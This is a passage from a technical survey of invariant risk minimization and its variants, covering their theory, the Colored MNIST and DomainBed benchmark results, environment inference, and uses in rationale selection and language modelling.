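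In *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) add a penalty on the entropy of the representation given the label, β·H(Φ(X) | Y), to the IRMv1 objective. They model the learned feature as a·Z_inv + b·Z_sp, where Z_inv is truly invariant and Z_sp is only accidentally stable. They assume that, given the label, Z_inv and Z_sp are independent and that both features and their mixture have variance one, so a² + b² = 1. If Z_inv also has less entropy than Z_sp given the label, the mixture's conditional entropy is lowest at b = 0, and a tight enough limit on that entropy removes Z_sp.

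The argument depends mainly on the entropy assumption, which the data do not guarantee. The assumption cannot hold if both features are Gaussian given the label, as in the classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because with equal variances the features have equal entropy, and so does every mixture of them.

### Swapping the roles of label and prediction

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to an indirect comparison. For the squared error, a zero derivative means

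E_e[f(X)·Y] = E_e[f(X)²].

Full IRM requires the expected label for each prediction to equal a value that is the same in every environment. In IRMv1, that value is replaced by an average over the environment, so both sides of the equation can change between environments and still be equal. For the extra solution in the two-bit model, both sides are 0.70 in the first training environment and 0.67 in the second.

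Huh and Baidya's alternative, MRI, reverses the conditioning and requires the expected prediction given the label to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, only requires E_e[f(X)·Y] to be the same. With two environments, the penalty is half the squared difference between the two values. For a linear model, this constraint is linear in the weights, so with a convex loss every local minimum is global. Huh and Baidya prove that it removes all spurious features from linear models if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the averages of spurious feature times label are in general position. Their proof does not assume Gaussian features, as the earlier classification theorem does.

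In the two-bit model, E_e[f·Y] is a·w₁ + b·w₂, which is the same in both environments only if the colour weight w₂ is zero. In the three-variable example it is s·(a₁ + 2a₂), so only multiples of X₂ − 2X₁ satisfy the constraint. This combination carries no information about Y, so the risk term reduces the prediction to zero. MRI assumes that the distributions of the label and of the invariant features do not change between environments, but in this example both do. The method is therefore poorly suited to problems where class proportions vary.

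### A bad penalty or a bad optimiser

When IRMv1 fails, the cause may be the constraint itself or the difficulty of satisfying it by gradient descent. Huh and Baidya offer a way to separate the two, because they trained with the same constraints in two ways. The *penalty method* is the usual IRMv1 procedure, with a large weight on the squared violation. The *augmented Lagrangian method* minimises

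R(f) + μ·‖c(f)‖² + κ·c(f),

where c(f) lists the violations and κ is a vector of multipliers that accumulates them during training. Persistent violations thus become more expensive, and a moderate μ of about 10 is enough.

The experiments used the original coloured digits and a second version with a digit error of 0.1. In the second version, the colour agrees with the label in 100% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The oracle is ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation.

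| Method | Original: risk in training and test | Original: test accuracy | Second version: risk in training and test | Second version: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.36 and 1.44 | 10% | 0.13 and 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 and 0.69 | 23% | 0.69 and 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 and 0.69 | 66% | 0.17 and 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1, penalty method | 0.62 and 0.66 | 63% | 0.46 and 0.40 | 86% |
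| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.63 and 0.64 | 65% | 0.25 and 0.29 | 90% |
| Oracle | 0.57 and 0.58 | 74% | 0.22 and 0.24 | 94% |

A risk of 0.69 is log 2, the loss of a model that always outputs zero. With the penalty method, IRMv1 collapsed to this solution in both versions. The augmented Lagrangian method found much better solutions for the same constraints, so the collapse is a failure of the optimiser. MRI-v1 never collapsed, which is consistent with its lack of a local minimum at zero in the linear case.

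IRMv1 was still not invariant with the better optimiser. In the second version, its risk rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 in the test environment, while MRI-v1's risk rose only from 0.25 to 0.29 with the same optimiser. This difference suggests that the IRMv1 constraint is responsible. Huh and Baidya find additional non-invariant solutions in a two-bit model of the second version and none for the original version. These solutions may not explain the whole gap, since Kamath and colleagues reported them for the logistic loss only at digit errors below 0.077. As in the two-bit model, accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because IRMv1 and MRI-v1 are about equally accurate.

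### Impossibility results that carry over

Changing the penalty does not help when too few environments are available. In the earlier Gaussian example with two spurious dimensions and two environments, the combination of spurious features along (1, 1)/√2 has the same joint distribution with the label and the invariant features in both environments. Any predictor that uses only this combination and the invariant features therefore has the same risk, last-layer gradient variance and expected output given the label in both environments. ERM's solution is such a predictor, so V-REx, Fishr and MRI leave it unchanged, and it is also an equilibrium of the IRM game.

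These penalties should also be small for the non-linear predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed, since it matches the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. The impossibility theorem of Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues for invariant features outside their training range applies to every deterministic algorithm, and therefore to all these methods. Memorisation is also a shared problem. When Krueger and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits for long enough with ERM alone, the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties both approached zero.

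### Inferring the environments

All the methods so far need to know which environment each example comes from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, tried to do without this knowledge. Their method, EIIL, starts from a reference model, usually one trained with ERM, and searches for the division of the data that makes this model violate the invariance condition most. It then trains an invariant model on the inferred environments. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes the version with two environments, in which each training example i has a probability q_i of belonging to the first. With the IRMv1 penalty, the search is

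maximise Σ_e (∂R_e(w·f_ref)/∂w at w = 1)² over q,

where f_ref is the reference model and q determines how much each example counts towards the risk R_e.

If the reference model relies on colour, the search tends to put digits whose colour matches their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then becomes extremely unstable, and the second stage discards it. If the reference model relies on shape, the same procedure makes shape look unstable. Creager and colleagues observed both outcomes. EIIL generalised better than IRM given the true environments when more than 20% of the labels were wrong, but failed when fewer than 10% were wrong and shape was the better predictor. They left open how to choose a reference model in general.

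No method can avoid this problem using only pooled inputs and labels. For example, the digit could disagree with the label in 15% of cases in every environment, while the colour disagrees in 10% of cases in one environment and 20% in another of equal size. In the pooled data, each feature then disagrees with the label 15% of the time, independently of the other given the label. The pooled data would have exactly the same distribution if colour were the stable feature and the digit the unstable one, so an algorithm needs further information or an assumption to tell the two cases apart. EIIL in effect assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature.

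*ZIN* (2022) infers environments from auxiliary information Z, such as the time or place of each observation. A function ρ(Z) assigns each example to K environments with weights that add up to one. Training chooses ρ to maximise the invariance penalty and the model to minimise the risk plus that penalty. ZIN measures the penalty by fitting a separate classifier in each inferred environment and checking how far the shared classifier is from optimal there. Because ρ depends only on Z, it cannot divide examples simply by whether their colour matches their label, unless Z reveals whether they match. The user has to know that Z tracks changes in the spurious features and not in the stable ones. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) summarises another method, HRM, which alternates between clustering the data into environments and learning an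 invariant predictor.

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, compared these methods on simulated data in which the strength of a spurious feature changes halfway through the simulated period. When that strength fell from 0.999 to 0.7 while the stable feature's stayed at 0.9, EIIL had an average test accuracy of 39%, compared with 76% for ERM. ZIN, which was given the time, reached 87.7%, almost the same as IRM with the true environments. When the spurious feature was stronger than the stable one in both halves, at 0.999 and then 0.9 against 0.8, EIIL reached 70% and ERM 53%. One would expect these results if EIIL discards whichever feature the reference model relies on.

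### Total variation and a learned penalty weight

Lai and Wang also reinterpret the IRMv1 penalty. *Total variation* measures how much a function changes over its domain, and for a smooth function it is the integral of the length of its gradient. Image processing uses it to remove noise while preserving sharp edges. If the final predictor w is a random quantity that depends on the environment, the average IRMv1 penalty is E_w[|∇_w R|²], a squared or L2 form of total variation. Lai and Wang replace it with an L1 form:

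minimise E_w[R(w∘Φ)] + λ·(E_w[|∇_w R(w∘Φ)|])² over Φ.

The L1 form averages the sizes of the gradients before squaring. For derivatives of 0.3 in each of two environments, both forms give 0.09. For derivatives of 0.6 and 0, the L2 form gives 0.18 and the L1 form still gives 0.09, so the L1 form penalises a violation concentrated in one environment less. Lai and Wang expect the L1 form to produce a risk that stays constant over ranges of environments, as total variation keeps regions of an image constant. But both forms are zero in exactly the same cases, so with a scalar w the L1 form fails to penalise the same non-invariant predictors as IRMv1.

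The theory also assumes much of what training is meant to achieve. It requires that the environment affect the risk only through w, not through the representation Φ. Lai and Wang defend this condition on the ground that Φ is supposed to be invariant. The theory recovers the worst-case risk over all environments only if λ varies with Φ and if the training environments, suitably extended, include every environment that can occur.

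Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, supply the variable λ. A second network with weights Ψ takes the weights of Φ as its input and outputs λ(Ψ, Φ). Training solves

min over Φ, max over Ψ of E_w[R(w∘Φ)] + λ(Ψ, Φ)·(E_w[|∇_w R(w∘Φ)|])².

Since the squared term is never negative, the maximisation always pushes λ up until it reaches the assumed bounds on the weights or training ends. The convergence theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it sets the length of step k to 1/kᵖ with p > 1. The total distance the weights can travel is then finite, so they converge whether or not they have reached a good solution.

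Wang and colleagues found that the learned weight did better than a fixed one on all seven datasets. On face photographs in which smiling correlates with gender, for example, it raised the average accuracy of the L1 version from 77.5% to 79.5%. The L1 form's advantage over the L2 form is less consistent. On the same photographs with inferred environments, Lai and Wang had reported 83.7% for the L1 form and 76.7% for ZIN, its L2 counterpart. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found the reverse, with 68.8% for L1 and 71.6% for ZIN, and ZIN also did better on the simulated data and on house prices. With labelled environments, the L1 form remained ahead on four of five tasks, though its lead in the classification tasks was mostly about one percentage point or less. The two papers' results differ by much more than that. For the same stated simulation settings, the average accuracy of IRM is 74.5% in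 the earlier paper and 86.7% in the later one.

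## Whether invariance penalties beat ordinary training in experiments

Much of the experimental evidence for invariance penalties comes from one small dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the experimenter sets how reliably each feature predicts the label. IRM beats ERM there by a wide margin. The margin mostly disappears on ordinary photographs from different sources, and researchers disagree about whether the method, the benchmarks or the training procedure is at fault.

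### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, and then flip a quarter of the labels at random. They colour each image to match its final label, except in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the flipped labels, a rule that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time, whereas following the colour gives 85% accuracy on average in training. A learner that minimises training error will therefore rely more on the colour than on the digit. The table shows accuracies for a small fully connected network, averaged over ten runs, and for two hypothetical rules.

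| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour alone (hypothetical) | 85% | 10% |
| Best invariant rule (hypothetical) | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most that colour and digit together allow on unseen images from these environments, so the network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. From training to test, accuracy falls by 70 percentage points for ERM, about 4 for IRM and half a point for the greyscale network. IRM removed most of the colour's influence, but its test accuracy is still 6 points below the greyscale network's, a difference that Arjovsky and colleagues call slight.

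### Choosing the penalty weight without test data

The penalty weight λ behind these results was about 91,257. Ramé and colleagues report that it came from a random search over 50 settings, which also fixed the learning rate, the network size and the 190-step warm-up. Arjovsky and colleagues say they chose λ for their linear simulations using one of the training environments, but they name no criterion for choosing the best setting for the coloured digits.

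The IRM network's hyperparameters were probably not chosen for accuracy on fresh images from the training environments, because using colour raises that accuracy and the IRM network is 17 points less accurate in training than ERM. This has led to the objection that the reversed test environment must have guided the choice. If it did, 66.9% overstates the accuracy a user without access to that environment would obtain.

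Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, made the general form of this objection in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They point out that if a paper omits its selection rule, readers cannot rule out that test data played a part. They also call an algorithm incomplete if it has no method for choosing its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. Choosing them is itself a learning problem and also needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, in practice, networks that did well on validation data from the training environments often did badly at test, and attributes this to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

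### Variations on the coloured digits

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) changed one property of Colored MNIST at a time. They always set the penalty weight λ to 1 for the first 100 steps and 10,000 after that.

In their first experiment, the two training environments differed in how often the colour disagreed with the label. The average was held at 20% while the gap between the environments grew from zero. IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as there was any gap, rose above chance at a gap of about 5 percentage points, and approached the greyscale network's 70.6% as the gap widened. This may help explain why Guo, Zhang and colleagues found, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, that IRM can deteriorate sharply when the spurious correlation is very strong. If the colour is wrong in at most 5% of cases in every environment,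 the gap cannot exceed 5 points.

Adding environments did not improve test accuracy when their disagreement rates stayed within the same range. With rates spread between 10% and 30%, accuracy was 70.1% for two environments, 69.6% for three and 68.4% for ten. This is expected under the two-bit model, because two environments already determine its solutions for the whole family of environments.

In their second experiment, Choe and colleagues made the stable feature slightly unstable by letting the share of flipped labels differ between the training environments while keeping its average at 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that IRM should degrade gradually in this case because its objective changes smoothly with the data, whereas a statistical test either accepts or rejects a feature. With a difference of 5 points, IRMv1 reached 70.4%, compared with 66.2% when the shares were equal.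 The increase may arise because a small weight of opposite sign on the colour can balance the derivatives if the environment with more flipped labels also has the less reliable colour. Such a weight helps once the correlation reverses.

At a difference of 10 points, the digit was as unstable as the colour and accuracy fell to about 50%. At larger differences, accuracy approached ERM's because the colour was now the more stable feature. IRMv1 thus relies on whichever feature varies less, which is intended but risky. If annotators are careful in one hospital and careless in another, the penalty may favour a scanner artefact over the disease.

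IRMv1's advantage over ERM also depends on how much the spurious feature adds to prediction. When Choe and colleagues weakened the colour so that it disagreed with the label in 45% and 35% of cases, IRMv1 matched the greyscale network at 71.6%, while ERM reached 61.6%. When they restored the original colour rates but flipped no labels, ERM reached 92.7% and IRMv1 only 91.0%, even though IRMv1 trained for 10,000 steps instead of 500. The greyscale network reached 97.9%, so the colour still reduced accuracy despite the penalty. Choe and colleagues suspect that the colour rates differed too little relative to such a strong stable feature. Kamath and colleagues also found their failures of IRMv1 in cases where the digit predicts the label very well.

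IRMv1 still beat ERM when there were more classes, each with its own colour, but its accuracy fell from 67.6% with two classes to 62.0% with five and 58.6% with ten. ERM scored 19.6%, 41.0% and 39.2% respectively, while the greyscale network stayed near 72%.

Choe and colleagues also tested the design on text. They took sentences from film reviews, flipped a quarter of the sentiment labels and ended each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark that usually matched the label. When the link between punctuation and label reversed, a model that averages word vectors scored 30.4% with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1. Without the added punctuation, ERM scored 61.5%. They report choosing, out of 50 settings, the one with the highest minimum accuracy over three test sets, including the reversed one. Each test set has only about 290 sentences, so each accuracy has a sampling error of almost 3 points.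 That is small compared with the 31-point gain over ERM, but IRMv1 and ERM without the added punctuation may differ by more than the 0.1 points measured.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed testbed and used it to compare nine algorithms under identical conditions on seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are synthetic, Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits. The other five contain real images and include PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), VLCS (four photo collections) and the wildlife pictures of Beery and colleagues. They tested on each environment in turn, training the networks on the rest. They gave every algorithm 20 random hyperparameter settings and ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

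The study applies three selection rules to the same networks:

- *Training-domain validation* keeps the network with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains without one of the training environments, measures accuracy there, repeats this for each of them and retrains with the best settings.
- *Test-domain validation* uses held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. They limit it to one look at each of the 20 finished networks, with no early stopping.

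The next table gives the average accuracies of ERM and IRM, with the six datasets other than Colored MNIST combined.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Other six, ERM | Other six, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

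Under each model-selection rule, no algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy over all seven datasets by more than one point. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat the best earlier results the study lists for four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did well because they used a larger network (ResNet-50, a standard image classifier), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They add that other methods might gain from the same improvements, so their result does not refute earlier work.

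The figures for Colored MNIST average over three choices of test environment, only one of which reproduces the original experiment. If the reversed environment is among the training data, colour predicts the label poorly in the pooled data, and ERM learns the digits without a penalty. Two scores near 73% and one near 10% average to 52%. Both methods obtained this average with training-domain validation, so the penalty brought no visible benefit under this rule.

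By the same arithmetic, with the oracle, ERM reaches roughly 30% accuracy in the reversed environment and IRM roughly 65%, close to the original 66.9%. This answers part of the objection about tuning: IRM's original advantage did not come only from access to test data, since ERM with the same access remains far behind. But the experiment then shows only that a good penalty weight exists, and a user with only the two training environments has no evident way to find it.

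Leave-one-domain-out validation selects for accuracy in an environment that the network has not seen, but it cannot work with an invariance penalty when there are only three environments. Holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves a single training environment, and the penalty needs at least two to compare.

With oracle model selection, IRM averages 69.2% over all seven datasets and ERM averages 68.9%, but IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM trails by 1.8 points on average. With training-domain validation, it trails by 1.1 points on those six, mostly because of DomainNet, a large collection of images in several styles, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the remaining five, the two methods differ by 0.2 points on average.

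Arjovsky and colleagues conceded that methods that match the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM, because the distribution of digits and labels is the same in every environment. C-DANN, the method of this kind in DomainBed, scored 62.0% on Colored MNIST with the oracle, 8 points below IRM.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

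IRM's defenders can reply that most of DomainBed doesn't test whether a method avoids unstable shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that, except in Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image determines its label. For example, a dog is labelled a dog in both a sketch and a photograph. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* predicts similar results for ERM and IRM under changes of this kind, so a tie on PACS is weak evidence about how they compare when there is an unstable shortcut.

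Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz have their own doubts about these datasets. They ask why a network should be able to classify cartoons after seeing only photographs, since anyone who needed such a classifier would label a few cartoons. They would prefer tests with medical images from different hospitals or driving data from different cities.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, supply some of the missing comparisons. They built several datasets, each with a deliberate shortcut, and tested each network in a range of environments. The table's first row uses the original digits, the second uses coloured objects, and the third pairs small photographs with handwritten digits, which act as the shortcut. The fourth uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task there is to detect a smile, and the shortcut is hair colour. The spread is the difference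 between the results in the best and worst test environments.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, IRMv1 | Spread, ERM | Spread, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.2% | 68.3% | 90.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Coloured objects | 41.1% | 64.4% | 86.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Photographs with digits | 40.4% | 61.5% | 85.5 points | 7.2 points |
| CelebA | 72.4% | 72.5% | 10.7 points | 10.2 points |

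The second and third rows show that the gain does not depend on handwritten digits or a tiny network, since both used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The CelebA row is harder to interpret because ERM relied much less on the shortcut, which left IRMv1 less to correct. Still, a spread of more than 10 points remained, and the penalty hardly reduced it, so the absence of a shortcut cannot fully explain weak results on real photographs.

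In their workshop presentation, Choe and colleagues list IRM's need for diverse training environments among its limitations. They say that many existing datasets lack such environments, and that ERM might do just as well on datasets that have them.

### Batch size and the choice of test environment

A different defence is that researchers trained and tested the method badly. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all earlier work on the coloured digits had copied the original procedure, which computes each update from all 50,000 training images. Small random batches add noise to the updates, which can help a network escape poor local minima. Zhang's team retrained seven methods, including IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr and the IRM game, with batches of about 1,000 images.

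Training with small batches instead of the full training set raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4%, and all seven methods improved. The best of three techniques designed for large batches reached 67.6%. The version that penalises the gradient with respect to a full final layer, not just a scalar multiplier, had been the weakest with the full training set at 65.4%, but with small batches it scored 68.4%, level with the rest. Earlier differences between variants may therefore reflect the optimiser as much as the penalties. But the average gain of 1.4 points is small compared with the gap of about 19 points between these methods and ERM, and the greyscale network is still ahead at 73.4%.

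Their second criticism is that methods are tested in only one environment. They used 19 test environments, varying the rate at which colour disagrees with the label from 5% to 95%. At the usual rate of 90%, the IRM game did best, followed by Fishr and IRMv1. At rates below 40%, the order was reversed. The game may have learned to use colour the wrong way round, which helps only when the correlation reverses. With full-batch training, the game's accuracy varied by 8.8 points across the environments and IRMv1's by 3.4.

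Average accuracy over these environments can also mislead. A network that looks only at the colour averages exactly 50%, because its successes and failures balance, and this is close to ERM's 49.2%. The average doesn't show the spread of about 90 points across the environments.

Even with better training, using batches of 256, IRMv1 remained slightly behind ERM on the photograph datasets PACS and VLCS. Zhang and colleagues proposed a variant, BLOC-IRM, which trains a final predictor for each environment, averages these predictors and adds a penalty for any environment in which the average is not optimal. It beat ERM on both datasets, but by only 0.4 points.

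### Similar environments and large networks

In 2025, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* attributed the weakness of IRMv1 to training environments that are too similar and networks that are too large. It proves that if the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the derivative can change with the multiplier. If the derivative were larger, one gradient step on the multiplier would push the risk below zero, which is impossible for a non-negative loss.

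The bound makes the memorisation problem more precise. Similar environments worsen the problem, because one spurious feature can then keep the risk low in all of them. But the theorem has no term for similarity, and its bound is weak when the risk stays high. On Colored MNIST, with a quarter of the labels flipped, a network can make δ small only by memorising.

The proposed remedy applies the idea behind V-REx to the penalty. It squares the derivative for each example before averaging, then penalises either the variance of the results across environments or an exaggerated version of the worst environment's result. The paper tests this on simulated data with five causes and five effects of the label, where e sets the scale of the causes and of the noise in the effects. The table shows the average squared error in the causes' weights, whose true value is 1.

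| Values of e in training | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

All three methods get worse as the environments become more alike, in agreement with Choe and colleagues. A model that gave every cause a weight of zero would have an error of 1, so no method in the last row usefully recovers the causes. More environments do not make up for a narrow range. IRMv1 had an error of 0.68 with three environments between 0.1 and 1, and 1.18 with five between 0.1 and 0.5.

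The improvement over IRMv1 is less certain than it appears in the table. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the first IRMv1 figure has a standard deviation of 0.84. The search tried only λ = 1 and λ = 10, which may be far too low for IRMv1, because the three-variable example needs values in the tens of thousands.

The remedy has a further problem, which these simulations cannot show because their label noise is the same in every environment. Squaring before averaging brings back the noise bias that Arjovsky and colleagues avoid with pairs of batches. In the three-variable example, with half the squared error as the loss, the new quantity is 100 and 400 in the two environments for the stable rule Ŷ = X₁, but 23 and 43 for Ŷ = X₂. The remedy therefore favours the effect over the cause when label noise varies, as V-REx does.

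On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, test accuracy was 30.9% for ERM, 64.7% for IRMv1, 68.1% for the variance version and 66.8% for the worst-case version. The IRMv1 penalty fell almost to zero during the last 50 passes through the data while test accuracy stayed below that of the new versions, which supports the claim that a network can satisfy the penalty without becoming invariant. The evidence on network size is weaker. Moving from a network with 0.3 million parameters to ResNet-18 (11.7 million) lowered IRMv1's accuracy only from 65.7% to 64.7%, less than the variation between runs of the smaller network. However, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all methods did worse when they widened the layers of the original network. The largest model in these comparisons is DomainBed's ResNet-50, so we can infer little from them about today's large pretrained models.

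*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization* also argues that the variants miss the invariant features because they gain accuracy in new environments at the expense of accuracy in familiar ones. On Colored MNIST, this trade-off is not conclusive evidence, because even a perfect method's training accuracy must fall from 85% to 75% when it stops using colour.

Three studies report accuracies for both IRMv1 and ERM on the same two datasets of photographs without a built-in shortcut. The absolute accuracies differ between studies because they used different networks and test environments.

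| Study | PACS, ERM | PACS, IRMv1 | VLCS, ERM | VLCS, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, training-domain validation | 85.7% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70.0% | 68.9% | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* | 76.7% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 58.4% |

IRMv1 trails ordinary training by about one point on PACS in every study, and on VLCS neither method leads consistently. The 2025 remedies did not change this on PACS, where the best reached 76.5%. DomainBed's finding that penalties bring no clear gain on such data therefore still stands. The large gain on coloured images also stands, and has now appeared with several networks, batch sizes and penalties. Choosing the penalty weight, λ, also remains a problem. The 2025 experiments set it to one million for the coloured images and to 1 for the photographs, and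 they again used the test environment to select the final models for the coloured images.

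## The penalty in language modelling, rationale selection and adversarial training

Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to have uses beyond classifying images. Their 2019 paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional students. One suggests treating the episodes of reinforcement learning as environments, so that a policy keeps the behaviour that reliably leads to reward. The other does the same with groups of people, so that those with the same relevant features are treated alike whatever their group.

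Later researchers have applied the idea to tasks whose data do not come divided into environments. Four questions help to judge such a transfer:

- What counts as an environment?
- Whose loss does the method penalise?
- What does a penalty of zero guarantee?
- Does a control experiment separate the effect of the penalty from that of extra data or other changes to training?

The last question matters because moving the penalty to another training objective often changes several things at once, whereas IRM and ERM were trained on the same images in the coloured-digit experiments.

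### Choosing the words that justify a prediction

A *rationale* is a short part of a text that is enough to predict the label. The usual method selects the words from which a second network can best predict the label. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invariant Rationalization* that this criterion accepts any words that correlate with the label. For example, beer reviewers rate smell and taste separately, but a beer that smells good usually tastes good too. Remarks about taste can therefore predict the smell score about as well as remarks about smell.

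They illustrate the problem with binary variables. The remark on smell, X₁, determines the smell score Y, up to some noise, and the overall verdict X₂ depends on Y. X₁ and X₂ each agree with Y 90% of the time, so prediction alone gives no reason to prefer X₁. In a second environment, 60% of the remarks on smell are positive instead of 50%, so good scores are more common. This small change is enough to tell X₁ and X₂ apart, because the chance of a good score rises from 90% to 92.6% given a positive verdict but stays at 90% given a positive remark on smell.

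The environment here is a group of reviews, and the constraint is that knowing the group adds nothing to the rationale Z:

H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z),

where E is the environment and H is the conditional entropy, the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor can reach from the given information. Chang and colleagues enforce the constraint with three networks. A generator selects the words, one predictor sees only those words, and another sees the words and the environment. If L_i and L_e are the lowest losses of the two predictors, the generator minimises

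L_i + λ·h(L_i − L_e),

where h is an increasing function. The penalty thus falls on the generator whenever the environment helps to predict the label from the words it has selected.

With unrestricted predictors and unlimited data, a gap of zero means that the label is independent of the environment given the rationale. This is a stronger guarantee than a zero IRMv1 penalty, and it excludes the non-invariant solutions that IRMv1 accepts. In practice, the gap can look small because the second predictor has not learned to use the environment. The true gap can also be tiny. In the smell-score example, with equal data from both environments, it is about 0.0012 for the overall verdict, compared with a loss of 0.32. For the penalty to have much effect, the environments must differ more than this or λ must be very large.

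In their first experiment, on 50,000 film reviews, Chang and colleagues made the training environments differ more. They put a comma or a full stop at the beginning of each sentence. The mark matched the sentiment label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 10% and 30% in the test data. The gap for the punctuation alone is about 0.032. Without the constraint, the generator selected the added punctuation in 78% of the test reviews, and accuracy was 72.3%. With the constraint, it never selected the punctuation, and accuracy was 87.1%.

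The second experiment used real beer reviews and compared the selected words with sentences people had marked as about each aspect. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for rationales of 20 words. The three-player baseline has an extra network that tries to predict the label from the words left out.

| Aspect | No constraint | Three-player baseline | Invariance constraint |
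|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

Validation accuracy differed by less than five percentage points between the methods for each aspect, so it would hardly have shown that two of them were relying on the wrong sentences. The invariant method did not always score higher than the three-player baseline. For aroma with 10-word rationales, it scored 32.4 and the baseline 32.6.

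The unconstrained method trains on the same reviews and corresponds to λ = 0, so extra data cannot explain the gain. But Chang and colleagues used their knowledge of the spurious features twice. They tuned on validation data in which the punctuation was uninformative or the ratings of different aspects were less closely related, and they formed the beer environments by measuring how well the other aspects' ratings predicted the target rating. Because this measure depends on the target rating, the label may not be exactly independent of the environment even given the right sentences. They suggest the brand of beer as a more natural environment but do not use it in their experiments. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) uses the same constraint and three networks to reduce bias in toxic language classifiers.

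### Text sources as environments

Text often divides naturally into environments by source, such as encyclopedias, news and subtitles. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) use such sources to continue training two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to predict a hidden word from its context. The shared body of the network is the representation Φ, and each source e has its own output layer, or head, w_e. The model averages the heads' scores and turns the average into probabilities. Batches come from each source in turn, and each batch updates only the shared body and its own source's head.

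This schedule adapts the IRM game, in which each environment adjusts its own predictor to lower the loss of the joint prediction. The loss contains no penalty, so the corresponding guarantee concerns an equilibrium of the game. It is doubtful that training reaches one. Peyrard and colleagues report that the heads move apart during 5,000 steps of training, and that heads trained on different domains move further apart than heads trained on samples of the same domain. But the predictors also drift apart in the three-variable example, where the game has no equilibrium, so the drift is not evidence of convergence.

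The experiments include two controls. One gives each source a separate head but doesn't average the heads' predictions. The other averages the predictions but updates all the heads on every batch, so it differs from the invariant method only in the update rule. The next table gives results for DistilBERT. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Separate heads | Averaged heads | Invariant method |
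|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on clean articles after training with noise | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.66 | 4.43 |
| Gender bias with sources of unequal size | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.322 | 0.309 |
| Perplexity on training domains | 26.02 | 22.73 | 22.31 | 20.25 |
| Perplexity on new domains | 31.52 | 31.16 | 32.80 | 30.32 |

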